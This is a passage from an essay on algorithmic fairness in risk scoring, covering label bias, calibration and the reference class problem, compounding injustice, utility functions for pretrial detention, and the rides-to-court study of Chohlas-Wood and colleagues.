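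Group membership meets this condition in the arrest example, because it predicts arrests but not crime. If the groups are the same size, a model that leaves it out gives everyone a score of 25%. The average squared gap between the scores and the true risk of 60% falls from 0.1250 to 0.1225, and the court treats the two groups alike. But the scores are no longer calibrated to arrests by group, since police arrest 20% of one group and 30% of the other. They are also still far below the true risk. A cutoff based on the harm of crime doesn't make sense for a score that counts only the crimes that lead to arrest.

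Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested the idea on 25,918 felony arrest cases from a large US county between 2013 and 2019. One model predicted future arrests from a person's age and number of past arrests, and a fuller model also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed area. Nobody knew who had actually committed more crimes, so the researchers simulated this with a formula that included an adjustable term for the relationship between neighborhood and crime. For example, the formula gives a 30-year-old with two past arrests a 43% chance of offending outside a heavily policed area. Inside one, the chance is 31% if the term is −0.5 and 55% if it is +0.5. The simpler model predicted the simulated crimes better when the term was negative, and the fuller model did better when it was sufficiently positive.

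They also used the health data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released, which include a measure of actual need. They compared two models that predicted medical costs. The fuller model used 150 predictors, including race, sex, age and past costs, while the simpler one used only the 128 that described current health. They then checked which patients had at least three chronic diseases the following year. At every program size they considered, the simpler model identified more of these patients and enrolled more Black patients.

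The health result is good evidence that extra data can do harm. But the researchers could confirm it only because they had a measure of need, and a hospital with that measure could train its model on need directly. The felony data include no such measure of the real outcome, so which model is better depends on an assumption that can't be tested with arrest records. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues acknowledge that the choice often rests on unverifiable assumptions. They suggest measuring the real outcome for a small sample of people, or trying a wide range of plausible assumptions. If one model performs best under all of them, the designer has a good reason to use it. If not, the method can only clarify what the disagreement is about.

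The designer also has to reconcile this advice with the example of the bank that scored applicants by ZIP code. The bank discriminated by leaving out useful information, but here leaving out the neighborhood may prevent unfair treatment. To tell the two kinds of case apart, the designer needs to know how police or lenders produced the data.

### What a calibrated score says about one person

A calibrated score may not mean the same thing for everyone who receives it, even if the label is perfect. The philosopher Lily Hu (2024) argues in *Does calibration mean what they say it means* that this is because each person belongs to many groups.

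In her example, 80% of the people with a score of 8 have the predicted outcome among Black people, white people, 20-year-olds and 35-year-olds alike. But the figure is 92.5% for men and 67.5% for women. Emily is a 20-year-old white woman with a score of 8, and 70% of the people who share all those traits have the outcome. Her risk could be 80% if we group her by race or age, 67.5% if we group her by sex, or 70% if we use all three. Only the 80% estimate is above a cutoff of 75%, so her treatment depends on which group we use.

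This is the reference class problem, an old puzzle in probability theory. Calibration by race would solve it only if race were the right grouping for every person, which Hu thinks is very unlikely. A designer also cannot calibrate an imperfect model within every group, because one possible group is everyone whose outcome the model got wrong.

Hu's main examples come from philosophers and legal scholars, including Hedden and Hellman, but her argument also applies to Goel's claim that a score should mean the same thing for each race. It is weaker against his threshold rule, which calls for the best estimate from all the available information, 70% in Emily's case. A consequentialist can add that a policy's total harm depends on how often outcomes occur over many decisions, even if nobody can say what one person's true risk is. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem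 At Scale*, similarly argue that statistical tools can reduce the problem when a model makes many predictions but can't solve it for one individual.

Still, Hu's argument weakens the idea that a single cutoff treats equally risky people equally. If the court never recorded Emily's sex, it would treat her as an 80% risk and detain her. Which defendants count as "equally risky" therefore depends partly on what the court chose to record.

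### When accurate data reflect injustice

In *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019), the law professor Sandra Mayson argues that the deepest problem is prediction itself, not bad data. She reasons that all prediction uses the past to guess the future, so in a racially unequal society any method, including a judge's intuition, will carry the inequality forward. She thinks removing predictors related to race or equalizing an algorithm's outputs is at best a superficial fix. She wants courts to specify which risks matter and, where possible, to respond to them with support instead of restraint.

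Mayson and Goel both want courts to focus on serious risks, but they disagree about what to do when nobody can measure a risk without racial distortion. Mayson thinks such a risk can't justify coercion by the state. Corbett-Davies, Goel and colleagues would compare a flawed algorithm with the alternatives, since the people who would otherwise decide also have biases. Mayson's position is more attractive if the court can release the defendant than if a judge will make the same prediction without an algorithm.

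Hellman explains why even a perfect measurement might not be enough. She uses "compounding injustice" to mean taking the effects of a past wrong as a reason to treat its victim worse. In her example, some people who received an inferior education because of their race have weaker skills as adults, and an employer turns them down for that reason. The employer may be right about their skills and may have had nothing to do with the schools. Hellman thinks the employer still has a reason not to reject them, because rejecting them builds on the original wrong. Other considerations can outweigh this reason. For instance, a hospital should still reject an incompetent surgeon, even if a bad school caused the incompetence.

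This objection differs from a concern about results. Suppose two applicants have equally weak skills, one because of a segregated school and the other because he never studied. If hiring either would have the same effects on everyone, a utility function based only on effects will rank them equally. Hellman would say that the employer has an extra reason not to reject the applicant from the segregated school.

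The principle against compounding injustice is hard to apply when injustice has affected nearly everything in a person's record, and especially hard in pretrial detention. If a court ignores a real risk of violence because poverty and discrimination helped cause it, the likely victims may be people who suffered the same injustice. In those cases, the principle is a better argument for supervision or help than for treating the risk as lower than it is.

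### Beyond the single decision

Some critics think that both Goel and his opponents focus too narrowly on the moment of decision. In *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, Fazelpour and Lipton (2020) borrow the distinction between ideal and non-ideal theory from political philosophy. Ideal theorists describe a perfectly just world and then try to close the gap between that world and ours. Non-ideal theorists start with an actual injustice and ask what causes it, what would help, and who is responsible for fixing it.

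They mainly criticize the formal parity rules that Goel also rejects. A rule requiring equal admission rates, for example, treats every departure from equality as the same kind of problem. But Black students are underrepresented at US colleges partly because of discrimination, while Asian students are well represented despite discrimination against them. A judge who denies parole to everyone also satisfies parity between groups, but violates individuals' rights.

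A parity rule can also entrench the pattern it is meant to change. In one experiment, an algorithm for admitting computer science graduate students had to select men and women at equal rates without seeing their gender. It did this by favoring applicants to subfields that already attracted more women, such as human-computer interaction. This left women applying to subfields with few women, such as machine learning, worse off.

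Goel could use all of these examples himself. But Fazelpour and Lipton point out that deploying a model that simply maximizes utility is also a social intervention. Researchers usually judge such models by their immediate statistics and ignore how they change society over time. This criticism applies to the 2017 model of detention, which counted only immediate utility, but it applies less well to the 2023 version, because Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggest that lenders consider long-run effects on community development.

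Ben Green makes a related argument about the wider field in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2022). He thinks the conflict between fairness measures looks inescapable because researchers analyze decisions in isolation. In the pretrial case, he would ask why one group has a higher risk of arrest, and why a high score should lead to something as harmful as jail. A city might do more good by using detention less, or by improving the conditions behind the difference in risk, than by adjusting an algorithm.

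Consequentialism allows other responses to risk, and Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out that a court could use rehabilitation instead of detention. But the threshold rule compares only the actions it is given. If the court can only detain or release people, a cutoff of 25% may be its best policy and still be much worse than something the city could do. Someone has to include that alternative in the comparison, and a risk score gives them no particular reason to look for it.

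Goel and his co-authors can also put social goals into the utility function. Suppose a college values each expected graduate at 1 unit and adds a bonus for admitting someone from an underserved school. An applicant from such a school with a 60% chance of graduating will rank above an applicant without the bonus who has a 70% chance if the bonus exceeds 0.1. The college can then pursue diversity openly and see how many expected graduates it gives up to do so.

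But the formula leaves open how large the bonus should be, and whether its purpose is to diversify the class or to make up for a wrong. The purpose affects who should get the bonus. If the college wants diversity, a student from a wealthy Black family might qualify. If it wants to avoid compounding the injustice of bad schools, it should look at what happened to each applicant, including those who wouldn't make the class more diverse.

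## Objections about rights, values and predicting crime

The college had to decide how large a bonus to give and to whom. Every utility function depends on choices like these. Some critics think designers make these choices badly or too early, and others think some harms don't belong in such a formula.

### Whose costs count

In *Racial Equity in Algorithmic Criminal Justice* (2019), Aziz Huq judges an algorithm by whether it helps or harms a minority group as a whole. He counts its effects on defendants and crime victims, and also the harm to a community when many of its members go to jail.

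These spillovers can change who should be detained. In the earlier example, detention did 1 unit of harm and preventing a violent crime was worth 4, so the cutoff was 25%. If each detention also does half a unit of harm to the defendant's family and neighbors, the cutoff rises to 37.5%. If each new detention does more damage in a neighborhood that has already lost many residents to jail, the cutoff there is higher still. A court that counted these harms might therefore want different cutoffs for different communities.

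Hellman, who would compare only the people an algorithm scores, illustrates the objection to Huq's test with an exam. Of the 38 well-prepared men who take it, 22 get a C, compared with only 6 of the 66 well-prepared women. If men mostly compete with other men for jobs, unprepared men who never took the exam will benefit, because fewer of their rivals have good grades. Hellman thinks this benefit plainly doesn't make the exam fair to men.

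The example is less convincing when applied to crime, because unprepared men have no claim to weaker competition, while people do have a claim to protection from violence. Hellman accepts that benefits to others matter morally. A court could agree with Hellman that an algorithm is unfair to the black defendants it scores and still have a strong reason to use it. But if the court looked only at the group's net benefit, it wouldn't see how much some members had lost for the sake of others.

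### Measuring harm and adding it up

Card and Smith (2020), in *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, are sympathetic to judging algorithms by their results but identify three obstacles: uncertainty, subjectivity and aggregation. A strict consequentialist counts every effect of a decision, however distant, but nobody can predict them all. People also disagree about how good or bad the effects are and how much the distant future matters. The 2017 model avoided much of this difficulty by counting only immediate effects, which amounts to giving the future no weight.

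Even with perfect forecasts, it is hard to compare one person's suffering with another's, and a simple sum doesn't show who suffers. Jailing 100 people for a day each adds up to the same total as jailing one person for 100 days. A designer can make each extra day count for more than the one before, but must then decide how much more. Card and Smith still think consequentialism is a good basis for criticizing formal fairness definitions. Their argument is a reason to distrust any particular utility function, and Goel's 2023 example of a divided admissions committee already allows for some disagreement about which one to use.

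Jørgensen, Weichwald and Peters (2026) point out in *Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them* that a utility function can also reward discrimination. In their example, an employer wants as many satisfied customers as possible. How many customers an employee satisfies depends on how well and how many hours the employee works, and parental leave reduces those hours. The employer therefore gains by using age and gender to guess which applicants will take leave. A more accurate guess makes the discrimination more effective. Because future leave doesn't affect what applicants write in their applications, the policy also satisfies causal rules such as counterfactual fairness.

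Jørgensen and colleagues propose a test for the utility function itself. The designer first chooses the "essential features", which an employer may legitimately use even if they are correlated with the protected trait. Here the essential feature is quality of work. The utility function is unfair if an employer who already knew the essential features could still do better by learning the protected trait:

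highest expected utility using essential features and protected trait > highest expected utility using essential features alone

To fix this, the designer can compare each employee's hours with the average for people with the same leave status. Guessing who will take leave then no longer benefits the employer. Jørgensen and colleagues would maximize this new function without constraining the hiring policy, so their remedy fits Goel's approach well. But an employer who cares only about customers will consider the new policy worse. Choosing the essential features is also a moral judgment, and it has to be made before anything is maximized.

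### Jailing people for what they might do

In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) argues that researchers have concentrated too much on discrimination. He asks whether it would be just to jail people because of their COMPAS scores if ProPublica had found that the tool had the same error rates for each race. He criticizes the field as a whole and cites the 2017 paper only in a list of works on error rates.

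If a court detains 100 people who each have a 60% risk of committing a crime before trial, about 40 of them would have committed no crime had they been released. A better risk score could reduce that number. But none of the 100 has yet committed the crime that the court is trying to prevent. A perfect score would spare the 40, while the other 60 could still object that they were detained for something they hadn't done. Treating every race alike wouldn't answer that objection either.

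Narayanan gives two reasons why such detention might be unjust, citing the legal philosopher Antony Duff and Bernard Harcourt's book *Against Prediction* (2007). It may fail to respect people as responsible agents, who can still choose not to offend. It also moves criminal justice away from rehabilitation and toward simply confining people. Narayanan doesn't take a side but calls the debate important.

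Defenders of detention can point out that governments also quarantine people with dangerous infections, who have done nothing wrong. A critic can answer that a defendant can choose not to commit a crime, while a sick person can't choose to stop being infectious. But potential victims have rights too, and few people would insist on releasing someone who was almost certain to kill. Unless the right is absolute, the court still has to decide how much risk justifies detention.

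### How high the cutoff should be

Researchers often avoid that decision. The 2017 estimates of the cost of fairness, for example, were based only on rules that detained 30% of defendants, so they don't show whether 30% was too many. Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson addressed the question in *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty* (2022). They asked survey respondents to choose between being the victim of a given crime and spending time in jail, and varied the length of the jail term. As Narayanan reports, they concluded that even a short stay in jail does grave harm, that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify detention, and that no existing risk assessment tool can identify people who pose such a risk.

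The answers matter so much because the cutoff is the harm of detention divided by the value of preventing the crime. If someone thinks a month in jail is three quarters as bad as being robbed, detaining a defendant for a month to prevent a robbery makes sense only if the risk of robbery is above 75%. If they think the two are equally bad, the cutoff is 100%, and no prediction can justify the detention. By comparison, about 60% of the Broward defendants with higher COMPAS scores reoffended within two years, and that figure includes minor crimes.

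Stevenson and Mayson therefore reach nearly the same position as someone who thinks predictive detention violates a right, but they do so by weighing its harms and benefits. Their result supports Goel's method but undermines courts' use of risk scores. If they are right, the choice between a single cutoff and equal error rates matters much less, because a court would detain few people under any defensible rule.

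The result depends on hypothetical choices, and someone who has never been to jail may misjudge what it is like. A choice between being robbed and being jailed also leaves out the fear that serious crimes cause in people other than the victim. Narayanan accepts that other methods might give different answers, but still thinks the comparison is worth making.

### Comparing algorithms with judges

An algorithm's defenders can reply that judges also predict crime, and do it badly. Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues compared judges' decisions with an algorithm's predictions in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). In one simulation, relying on the algorithm reduced crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the number of people jailed, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. They also found that these gains were possible while reducing racial disparities.

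This is a strong reply to anyone who would reject an algorithm as inaccurate or biased but leave the same decisions to judges. Real courts may not achieve the simulated gains, however, because judges decide how to use the scores. When Kentucky introduced risk assessment, white defendants benefited more than black defendants. Stevenson found that judges in mostly white rural counties loosened their bail practices more than judges in racially mixed urban areas. Within each county, releases rose by similar amounts for both races.

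Narayanan describes a study in which 10% of judges outperformed the algorithm when they overruled it, apparently by using information it lacked. Other judges overrule a score for moral reasons, such as the lower culpability of young defendants. An analyst who counts only crimes and detentions may record these decisions as mistakes.

Comparing the algorithm with judges does not address the objection about rights, which applies equally to a judge who jails someone on a hunch about the future. The comparison also does not establish how high a person's risk must be to justify jail, so an algorithm that jails 41.9% fewer people than judges do may still jail far too many.

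### Choosing values before seeing the options

To maximize utility, someone first has to write down what the decision is meant to achieve. Narayanan doubts that officials can do this, and draws on *The Science of "Muddling Through"*, a 1959 article by Charles Lindblom. Lindblom argued that administrators usually compare specific policies, and learn how much they value safety or freedom from which policy they prefer, rather than agreeing on their values first and then looking for the policy that serves them best. Their preference in one case may not carry over to the next, which may require a much larger sacrifice of one value for the other.

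If Lindblom is right, a legislature may have no answer yet when asked how many robberies it would accept to preserve a month of someone's liberty. Someone still has to give the algorithm a goal, and that choice may fall to the most persistent official or to programmers with no authority to make it. Narayanan thinks something like this has happened in organ transplantation, where algorithms have prioritized utilitarian goals over other values with little public debate.

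Angelina Wang, Narayanan and colleagues develop the objection in *Against Predictive Optimization* (2024), a critique of algorithms that decide how to treat people by predicting their futures. They argue that such algorithms need explicit goals from the start, and that decision makers have no principled way to set them. One example is the allocation of scarce COVID-19 vaccines. Another study had estimated that vaccinating the most socially active people first would save many more lives than vaccinating the oldest first. But that policy might reward risky behavior, and it neglects a duty to protect frail people. Wang and colleagues think the actual US policy balanced several values notably well.

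Narayanan also warns that predicting an outcome is different from knowing how to change it. Two students may be equally likely to drop out of college, one because of poor grades and the other to start a company. Counseling will probably help only the first. This is a problem for a rule based on risk alone, but Goel's general approach can avoid it by estimating each action's effect.

Narayanan and Goel also both reject fairness metrics as constraints, and Narayanan wants more cost-benefit analysis, including of things researchers usually leave out, such as human oversight and appeals. He adds that analysts must consider who bears the costs and take care with goods that have no market price, such as freedom. He proposes solving Lindblom's problem by letting people revise their goals as they see what policies those goals produce.

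### Rides to court

Goel and several co-authors had already tried something similar. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Be Fair*, studied how a public defender's office might give its clients free rides to court. In the United States, someone who misses a court date may face arrest and spend weeks in jail. The office can't afford a ride for everyone, so it could rank clients by

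(chance of appearing with a ride − chance of appearing without one) / cost of the ride

This ranking favors people who live near the courthouse. Suppose two clients each have a 75% chance of appearing without a ride and will certainly appear with one. If the first client's ride costs $20 and the second's costs $50, each dollar spent raises the chance of appearing by 1.25 percentage points for the first client and 0.5 for the second.

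In Santa Clara County, California, Vietnamese clients tend to live farther from the courthouse than White clients. Using records of 65,193 court dates, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues estimated that an office that followed the ranking with a budget of $50,000 a year would spend $6.86 per White client and $4.54 per Vietnamese client. Equal spending would pay for fewer rides, and more people might go to jail.

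They asked 297 Americans, chosen to resemble the adult population in age, sex and ethnicity, to pick from five ways of dividing rides between Black and White clients in an imaginary city. The vast majority would give up some court appearances to spend more on Black clients. Democrats and Republicans had similar preferences on average, but preferences varied widely within each party.

In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues reported a similar poll of 144 people, who saw these options:

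| Option | Black people who avoid jail | White people who avoid jail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 610 | 680 |
| B | 220 | 510 | 730 |
| C | 355 | 355 | 710 |
| D | 430 | 190 | 620 |
| E | 470 | 50 | 520 |

Only 19% chose B, which keeps the most people out of jail. C was the most popular option, and many people preferred to give Black residents an even larger share.

These polls partly address Lindblom's argument, because respondents saw what each policy would do and picked one, without having to say what equality was worth in the abstract. Goel's group wasn't replying to Narayanan, whose chapter came later.

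The designer then has to turn such choices into a formula. In the simplest version from *Learning to Be Fair*, the utility of a policy is

appearance rate − λ × (sum of the groups' spending gaps)

A group's gap is the difference between its spending per person and the overall spending per person, and λ is the weight on equality. Suppose the office spends $7 per person on one group and $3 per person on another of the same size. The average is $5, so each gap is $2 and the gaps total $4. If λ is 0.004, the penalty is 0.016, and the office should accept a drop of up to 1.6 percentage points in the appearance rate to make spending equal.

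The formula can also misrepresent some people's preferences. Someone might gladly move from B to C, which sends 20 more people to jail, but refuse a similar step toward equality that sent 200 more. A fixed λ can represent this person only if it sets the cutoff where they would. The formula also can't represent someone who chose D, because its penalty treats spending more on Black clients as just as bad as spending less. The designer would need to add a bonus for Black clients who appear in court. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues allow for more complicated formulas and describe them as approximations, so the office should show people the resulting policy and ask again.

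### Learning what the rides achieve

The people running a new program won't know how much rides help. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues designed an algorithm that learns this as clients arrive. For each new client, it uses data on earlier clients to estimate the effects of each kind of help, then calculates the best policy within the budget and applies it. It then records whether the client appears in court and updates its estimates.

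If the algorithm always chose the option with the best current estimate, it might stop offering a useful kind of help after a few unlucky results. One version therefore uses optimistic estimates, which lead it to try options with little data. Another, Thompson sampling, draws its estimates at random from the range the data make plausible.

The researchers tested the algorithm in 2,000 simulations with 1,000 clients each, using the Santa Clara data. The office had $5,000 and could offer a client a ride, a transit voucher or nothing. Both versions achieved more utility during the trial than assigning help at random and produced better policies for future clients. When the formula had no penalty for unequal spending, the optimistic version spent $3.36 less per Vietnamese client than the $5 average. A mild penalty reduced the gap to $2.21.

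This is good evidence that the method can pursue several goals at once, at least in simulation. But the method learns only the effects of rides. The researchers gave it the utility function, so the results don't show that an office could agree on one. They acknowledge that finding the right function is complex, and that people may not want to state openly how they would trade racial equality against other goals. They also point out that judges could reduce jail time more simply by issuing fewer warrants for missed court dates.

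### Can a survey protect a right?

Allocating free rides is a fairly easy case, since nobody has a right to one. Suppose a town surveys its residents about detention instead. Most of them don't expect to be arrested, so they are weighing their own safety against someone else's freedom. If they value preventing a violent crime at 4 units and put the harm of detention at 0.4 rather than 1, the cutoff for detention falls from a 25% risk of violent crime to 10%. A court that follows the survey will then jail people who have a 90% chance of not committing a violent crime.

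Stevenson and Mayson's question reduces this problem, because respondents have to compare being jailed themselves with being the victim of a crime. But their method still weighs liberty against safety, and liberty will get less weight if people become more afraid of crime. Someone who believes in a right not to be jailed on a prediction thinks the right should hold even then.

A designer could build such a right into the calculation. Card and Smith describe rights-based theories as limits on which actions or policies are available. The ride program already has one such limit, because its algorithm can't exceed the budget even if spending more would increase court appearances. A court could also rule out detention based on a prediction alone, then use a survey to choose among the remaining policies. But the court would have to impose that limit regardless of what the survey found, and Chohlas-Wood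 and colleagues base their approach on the belief that "there are not universal, context-independent constraints on policies".

In 2023, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues were more accommodating toward people who defend a fairness constraint on principle and admit its downsides. Such people might think it inherently wrong to use race in deciding whom to screen for diabetes, even if ignoring race leads to worse care. The researchers also called survey results just one input into a decision and said it is hard to know whom to survey.

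Goel and his co-authors don't claim that a majority should decide everything. *Learning to Be Fair* notes that the law may forbid an office to allocate rides by race, whatever the public prefers. A right against predictive detention could also override public preference, but it would have to rest on an argument about what the state owes defendants, because a survey can only measure how much other people are willing to give up for them.
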